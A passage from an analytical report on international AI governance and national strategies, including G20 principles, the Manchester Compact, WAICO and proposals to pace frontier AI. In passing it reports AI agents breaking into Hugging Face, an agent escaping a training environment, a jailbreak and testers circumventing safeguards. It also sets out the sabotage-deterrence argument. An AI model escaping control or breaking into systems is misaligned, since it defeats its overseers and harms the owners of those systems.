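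Even so, China and the EU accepted a text that reads much like American policy. One explanation is the chair's control over the agenda. Another is that the principles require so little that the EU could sign without changing the AI Act. Each list begins with "We aim to", and Gökkoyun (2026), in *ABD'den G20 üyelerine teknolojide "ortak ilke" çağrısı*, reports that the White House's Michael Kratsios said adopting the principles did not mean harmonising laws or standardising regulators.

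**The Manchester Compact.** Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027. Prime Minister Andy Burnham had already been pitching the country as an honest broker in September, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*. On 30 November Burnham proposed an agreement with four guardrails, which the Prime Minister's Office set out in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026):

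- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves purposes like science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham's main worry is AI that improves itself without human direction. He has offered other countries the help of Britain's AI Security Institute, which is to publish details of proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December.

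In Finnemore and Sikkink's terms, Britain is a norm entrepreneur with a one-year platform. Its testing expertise gives it some authority that France and India lacked, but its domestic law does not. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government wants an international agreement before it introduces a domestic AI law, although Parliament is pressing for stronger oversight at home. Warnock's limit, by contrast, spread with the backing of a working British regulator. Other governments may reasonably ask why they should accept independent checks that Britain has not yet made compulsory.

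The guardrails also differ in how easy they are to enforce. Everybody can endorse human control of AI, so the principle rules out very little until somebody defines it. Incident reporting and outside checks are more promising. American developers already report incidents under California law, and six companies promised outside audits in the White House Accord. A compact that set one reporting deadline for all companies would be less inspiring than a firm limit on AI, but a government could tell whether a company had missed the deadline.

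Krasodomski (2026) writes in *How the UK should push for safer AI* that Britain "needs the US and China on board". Both countries signed the Bletchley Declaration, but the Trump administration has since rejected global governance of AI. A British chair cannot adopt a G20 text over American objections.

### Does China gain where the United States withdraws?

At the UN Security Council in September 2025, Kratsios rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. CSIS argues that this left a leadership vacuum that China appeared ready to fill. Events in July 2026 fit this argument well. The United States sent a White House adviser to the Geneva dialogue, and nine days after it closed, 29 states signed up to a Chinese-led organisation with the UN secretary-general present.

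China was winning support before the United States stepped back. In 2024 each country led a resolution on AI in the UN General Assembly. Both passed by consensus, and each government co-sponsored the other's text. China's resolution was about helping developing countries build AI capacity. That is still China's main theme, and American withdrawal may have made it more attractive.

The United States has withdrawn from some forums but not all. It chaired the G20 talks, signed at New Delhi and gathered signatures for its own declaration at the Pax Silica summit in June. It avoids forums where it would have to accept other countries' rules and is active in those where it can write the text. China could therefore gain influence at the UN but not in the G20.

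Membership is a poor measure of influence. WAICO's 38 members are a fifth of the UN's and include no G7 country. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June and signed the WAICO agreement three weeks later, so at least one government saw no need to choose between them. Experts at a discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues called WAICO more of an optics exercise than a source of clear commitments. They also said that few African countries had taken part, which seems too harsh. MITSMR Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* lists ten African states among the first 29, though that is still less than a fifth of Africa's countries.

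The experts' doubts about commitments are harder to answer. The foreign ministry describes aims, such as developing AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction", but mentions no duty to test a model or report an accident. The voting rules could also make early decisions unrepresentative. The law professor Konstantinos Magliveras (2026) notes that the organisation can start work with only three members. Two-thirds of members make a quorum, and if consensus fails, two-thirds of those voting can decide. China and one other state could therefore pass a decision if there were three members, while a decision among 38 members would need at least 18 votes.

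What Chinese diplomats say also differs somewhat from what China does. At the G20 meeting in September, China's vice-minister of commerce supported the UN as the main channel for AI standards, according to Yicai's *二十国集团创新部长会议在美国北卡罗来纳州举行* (2026). Yet WAICO operates outside the UN system, according to Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026). A defender could answer that many specialised bodies also operate outside it, and that WAICO's founding agreement follows the purposes of the UN Charter.

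The gap between China's international promises and its domestic policy is wider on openness. Chinese officials promise to share AI with poorer countries, but their policy at home concentrates on spreading it through China's own economy. The sharing has come mainly from companies that publish open-weight models for their own commercial reasons. The experts in Tanner and colleagues' discussion had noticed some of these companies moving towards staged and partly closed releases. If the best Chinese models stop being free to download, WAICO's members will have to consider what else they gain from membership.

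## Strategies for leaders, close followers and other countries

A government that has joined the right organisations still needs an AI strategy, and the sensible choice depends on its country's current position in AI. The United States has a lead that it can protect, give up or bargain with. China is close enough to threaten that lead. Britain, Singapore and the EU have no developer at the frontier, so they need something else that the United States, China or their companies want.

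### Keep the lead and write the rules later

In 2025 the White House planned to stay ahead in AI and hold off on most rules. Anthropic makes a similar case for staying ahead, but it favours safety laws. It argues that democracies must lead in AI so that they can shape the rules and norms that govern it. They already have far more computing power than China, so their main task is to avoid squandering that advantage. Chhabra (2025), testifying for the company, told senators that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap.

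The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* criticises the export controls behind this strategy as sweeping and unilateral. It also objects that the advantages China was supposed to gain from reaching artificial general intelligence first were "unspecified". That is a fair criticism of how officials justified the controls, but the controls do seem to preserve much of America's advantage in chips.

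The harder problem is that deferring rules makes sense only if the leader will later get a chance to write them, with enough warning to write them well. In *Beyond the Space Race*, Scott doubts that such a moment will come. The space race had clear milestones, such as the Moon landing, but AI keeps improving without an endpoint, and the advantage of moving first may not last.

Supporters of deferring rules can argue that a government should wait for a specific danger rather than regulate imaginary ones, and that it can act fast when one appears. The US government acted within days of learning about the Fable 5 jailbreak in June 2026. But it had no law designed for the purpose, so it used export controls, and Anthropic could comply only by cutting off every user, in the United States as well as abroad. A leader that wants to defer rules should at least decide in advance who can stop a model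 and on what evidence.

### Build a lead and spend part of it on safety

Leopold Aschenbrenner wanted a lead partly for safety. He argued in *Situational Awareness* that a country two months ahead would have no margin for caution, while one two years ahead could slow down at the most dangerous stage, when AI begins to automate AI research.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, also wants to slow down without giving up the American lead. Two developments persuaded him. AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet. If developers had an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of ability, and used it for alignment research, he thinks they could greatly reduce the danger. His plan has three steps:

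1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access that its employees have.
2. Companies and governments in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of development.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance. The United States keeps its export controls in the meantime.

The time Amodei wants is much longer than the lead he has. If a leader three months ahead slows to two-thirds of its rival's pace, it loses a month of its lead every three months, and the rival catches up after nine months. By then the leader has made six months' worth of progress in nine months, which gives it three extra months for safety work. Slowing by a different amount would gain the same three months, because a leader acting alone can gain only as much time as the length of its lead. To gain a year or two, it needs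 a longer lead or a rival that also slows down.

If the leader slows down, the rival might slow down too without meaning to, because followers copy the leader's methods and train on its models' outputs, and they would have less to copy. If half of the rival's speed came from copying, the same three-month lead would last six months. Nobody has measured the share, but Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, accepts that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

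Critics doubt that a leader would give up any of its lead. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Amodei's company, Anthropic, is winning the race he wants to slow and was preparing to sell shares. He asks why the industry should police itself at all. Companies have made some sacrifices. Anthropic held back Mythos Preview in April. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped from a training environment. But each company decided for itself when to stop and restart. Amodei's November essay partly answers Karpf by proposing laws that would require testing, auditing and embedded evaluators, and would limit how fast AI can improve itself.

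A government also has to build the lead before anyone can use it. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a review of his forecasts, concludes that looser export controls and commercial deals took American policy in a different direction than he expected.

### Agree limits with rivals

On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed that frontier developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. They want shared limits so that careful companies do not fall behind careless ones. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable, but a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they present human control as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit it.

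One suggested metric is perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next fragment of a text. A score of 2 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely options. Lower scores are better. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called loss.

OpenAI's chief scientist had made the case for this measure eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). He argues that most of what modern AI can do comes from training a model to predict a very large body of text, so a measure of prediction tracks the underlying progress. He published OpenAI's own scores, although they help competitors see where the company stands. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that OpenAI's loss was about 0.99 at GPT-3.5, and that its models began to solve open mathematical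 problems at about 0.76. If those are natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell only from about 2.7 to 2.1, so negotiators would have to argue over the second decimal place.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but he sees serious problems with using loss as a limit. Each company measures loss on its own private code, so the scores are not comparable, and companies could game the measure. Loss also describes a model only after the initial stage of training, before reinforcement learning, in which developers reward the model for good answers. Kaplan gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, which both have a loss of about 0.904 but score 127 and 142.5 on the capability index that Anthropic uses.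 A cap on loss alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more dangerous.

Pachocki never proposed relying on loss alone, and Kaplan agrees that loss is a good research tool because it helps forecast how strong a model will be. A workable limit would probably combine loss with tests of the finished model, both run by outsiders.

Altman and Brockman leave the hardest parts of the proposal open: where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respect it, and what would happen to one that did not. If only American companies joined, Chinese developers could catch up with them at the limit and then pass them. Amodei adds that some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult without government support. However, a limit set well above every current model would not constrain any company until one approached it, so companies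 could agree on a limit now and use the time before then to bring in governments, including China's.

### Deter a rival by threatening sabotage

A close follower has little reason to wait while the leader builds something that could dominate it. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that it would not. Hendrycks runs the research non-profit Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time.

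Hendrycks and his co-authors expect states to sabotage any rival that seems close to building AI powerful enough to control the others. A state might begin with spying and covert interference in training runs, then move on to cyberattacks on power supplies and, as a last resort, physical attacks on data centres. In their account, neither side tries to become dominant because each knows the other would respond this way. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy. Katzke and Futerman count such attacks among the dangers of racing, whereas Hendrycks and his co-authors think the prospect of them could keep the peace.

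A threat to attack a rival's AI project works only if the state making it can notice the project in time, can damage it, and makes clear beforehand what would provoke an attack. Satellites can find a large data centre, but they cannot show whether its chips are training a superintelligence or answering customers' questions. AI also improves in small steps, so there is no obvious threshold for an attack.

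Sabotage has a mixed record. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq began a larger and more secret programme to enrich uranium. Stuxnet, a computer worm that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, broke about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but Iran replaced them and expanded its programme.

Defenders of the strategy can reply that sabotage only has to delay a rival, and that governments can lower the risk of war by stating their red lines and building data centres far from cities. Delay matters more in AI than it did in Iraq. An attack that set American developers back three months would erase most or all of their lead in general ability. That makes sabotage tempting for a follower that only wants to catch up, even if nobody is close to superintelligence, and a strategy meant for emergencies could become an ordinary way to compete.

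### Restrain both sides and check

Rivals could instead agree to slow down together. In Roussel and colleagues' model, two evenly matched states that fear a disaster enough would keep such an agreement as long as each believed the other was keeping it. They would need some way to check each other's compliance.

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government to prepare to coordinate with other countries on pacing automated AI research, according to IFP, a Washington think tank. Fortune (2026) reported that they wanted tools that could verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at the same time.

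Inspectors would have to do three things, each harder than the one before:

1. **Count the chips.** This is difficult from outside. The top of Cottier and Bye's range for the Horinger data centre was nearly four times the bottom. Inspectors could do much better inside the building, but they would also have to look for buildings that nobody had declared.
2. **Find out what the chips are doing.** The same chips can train a model or serve customers. Inspectors would need records of the work and a way to tell whether somebody had faked them.
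3. **Judge whether that work breaks the agreement.** If progress comes from thousands of small experiments, no single training run will give it away. Inspectors would have to see research results, which are what companies most want to hide.

The evaluation group METR has run into this last problem even when a company invited it in. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Much of the redacted evidence was also open to several interpretations. It is hard to imagine an American company showing Chinese inspectors evidence that it will not show the public, or a Chinese company showing its own to American inspectors.

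A Council on Foreign Relations analysis describes verified restraint as an extremely complex form of arms control and warns that there may be too little time to build it. It quotes Anthropic's view that well-resourced developers in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions and each would need to verify that the others had stopped.

The best reply is to start building verification tools before there is an agreement to verify. IFP recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures, and that countries with national AI institutes develop the technical methods together. The methods don't have to be perfect. If a secret project would take six months to gain a decisive advantage and inspectors discover it after two, the other side still has four months to respond. So far, the United States and China have agreed only to talks and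 a channel for incidents, neither of which involves inspections.

### Specialise in testing: Britain

A country with no frontier developer can still learn what frontier models do if it hires testers skilled enough that developers want their help. In 2023, Britain put £100 million into the team that became its AI Security Institute.

Several companies promised at the Bletchley summit to let governments test new models, but the following April Politico reported that most of the leading developers had still not let Britain's AI Safety Institute test theirs before release. By the end of 2024, the institute and its American counterpart had jointly tested new versions of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release.

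The institute's work has also led companies to change their products. In 2025 Anthropic said it had redesigned part of its safeguards after government testers found a general way around them. OpenAI fixed weaknesses that the institute had reported in ChatGPT's agent.

Britain has influenced other governments most clearly through its AI Safety Institute. The United States announced its own institute at the same summit, the 2023 meeting at Bletchley Park, and Japan, Singapore, Canada and South Korea followed within about a year. Several of the new institutes now run tests together. They are stronger evidence of a norm than signatures on a declaration, because each government had to pay for staff.

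Without the institute, the British government would have to take companies' word for what their models can do. But the institute cannot force a company to hand over a model or block a release, and its expertise did not keep British hospitals and researchers from losing access to Fable 5 when Washington cut it off in June 2026. A sceptic could also say that Britain gives rich companies free testing and a government name to mention in their publicity. Few countries could copy the strategy in full, because Google DeepMind's presence in London makes it much easier to recruit experts there.

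### Act as a trusted intermediary: Singapore

Singapore tries to be useful to both the United States and China. It belongs to the American-led Pax Silica, but in November 2025 its national AI programme released a version of its Southeast Asian language model built on Alibaba's Qwen.

In April 2025 Singapore hosted more than 100 researchers from 11 countries, including people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Tsinghua University. Their *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes research that rivals could share without any of them losing by it, such as better ways to measure risk. Singapore has also worked with NIST to show companies how its voluntary testing framework, AI Verify, matches the American risk framework.

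Singapore's most tangible influence is in its own region. In February 2024, the ten members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) endorsed a guide to AI governance that drew heavily on Singapore's model framework. But the guide is voluntary, and Vietnam later passed a law that looks more like the EU's.

Singapore has been less successful at changing relations between the United States and China. There is no good evidence that its meetings changed either country's policy, and Trump and Xi agreed on their incident channel during a state visit to the United States. An intermediary can host talks only if both sides want them, and either side could make it choose between them, as the United States made G42 choose between American and Chinese suppliers. Still, researchers who already know one another may find it easier to design inspections if their governments ever ask for them.

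### Pool markets and computing power

Middle powers could also bargain together. The EU already pools the markets of 27 countries, which has given it more influence over AI developers than diplomacy alone would have. Most large Western developers signed its code of practice, and the Commission can demand information from OpenAI and Anthropic. If Britain, Japan, Canada, South Korea and Australia adopted common requirements with the EU, the combined market would be about two-thirds larger than the EU's by GDP.

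But first they would have to agree on the requirements. Japan's law has no fines, South Korea's has very small ones, and the British government wants an international agreement before it legislates at home. A weak common rule would add little to what the EU can already demand. Washington could threaten the group with tariffs, though punishing six large trading partners would cost the United States more than punishing one.

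Pooling computing power has achieved less. European governments share a network of supercomputers, and the most powerful, JUPITER in Germany, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips of roughly the H100's generation. By Cottier and Bye's figures, that is about 2 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2. This is enough for universities to train useful models and for officials to test large ones, but not to compete at the frontier. The chips are American, so the pool reduces dependence on American models more than on American hardware.

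### When institutions set the pace

All these strategies aim mainly for access to the best models or control over them. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), the researchers Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan give governments a reason to value this less. They expect AI to be transformative and to keep improving quickly, but think its effects will come only as fast as people and organisations change. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's excellent performance on tasks whose results are easy to check and its much weaker performance on open-ended ones. They call for institutional reform and describe society's resilience, its ability to withstand and recover from harm, as the most neglected defence against AI.

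If they are right, a three-month lead is worth little to a country whose hospitals need five years to reorganise around AI. This fits Ding's argument that diffusion matters more than invention. It also challenges governance-first supporters who concentrate on frontier laws, because a 30-day review would do little either to hold the economy back or to prepare it. A government would do better to train inspectors, repair old software and decide who is liable when an AI system makes a mistake, which any country can do without permission from the United States or China.

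The argument is weakest for hacking. AI improves fastest at tasks where success is easy to check, and it is easy to check whether an attack worked. A criminal gang also does not need to reform any institutions before using a new model, but defenders do, because a hospital has to find the money and staff to update its systems. Slow institutions therefore delay the benefits of AI more than some of its dangers. That makes resilience more urgent, but it also means that a few months' head start for defenders can still matter.

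The balance between first deployment and governance looks different from each position:

| Country's position | What first deployment offers | Its chief danger | What governance offers | Its chief danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader (United States) | Early customers, and time to repair weaknesses before rivals have the same tools | Cutting safety work because rivals are close | Trust abroad, and a process ready for stopping a dangerous model | Slowing down alone and losing the lead |
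| Close follower (China) | Prestige and a chance to win the leader's customers | Taking reckless risks to overtake, or provoking sabotage | Fewer accidents, and a say in shared limits | Accepting limits that keep it in second place |
| Large market behind the frontier (EU) | Out of reach for now, though early adoption could raise productivity | Spending heavily on a race it is likely to lose | Binding rules for foreign developers | Writing rules that it lacks the experts to enforce |
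| Middle power with special expertise (Britain, Singapore) | Out of reach, though it can adopt other countries' models early | Depending on a supplier that can cut it off | Early access to models, or a role in talks between rivals | Losing that access or role when a company or larger state withdraws it |
| Smaller country that imports AI | Out of reach, though open-weight models offer cheap early use | Relying on systems that nobody in the country can check | Safer use in hospitals, schools and public services | Copying a law that it cannot afford to enforce |
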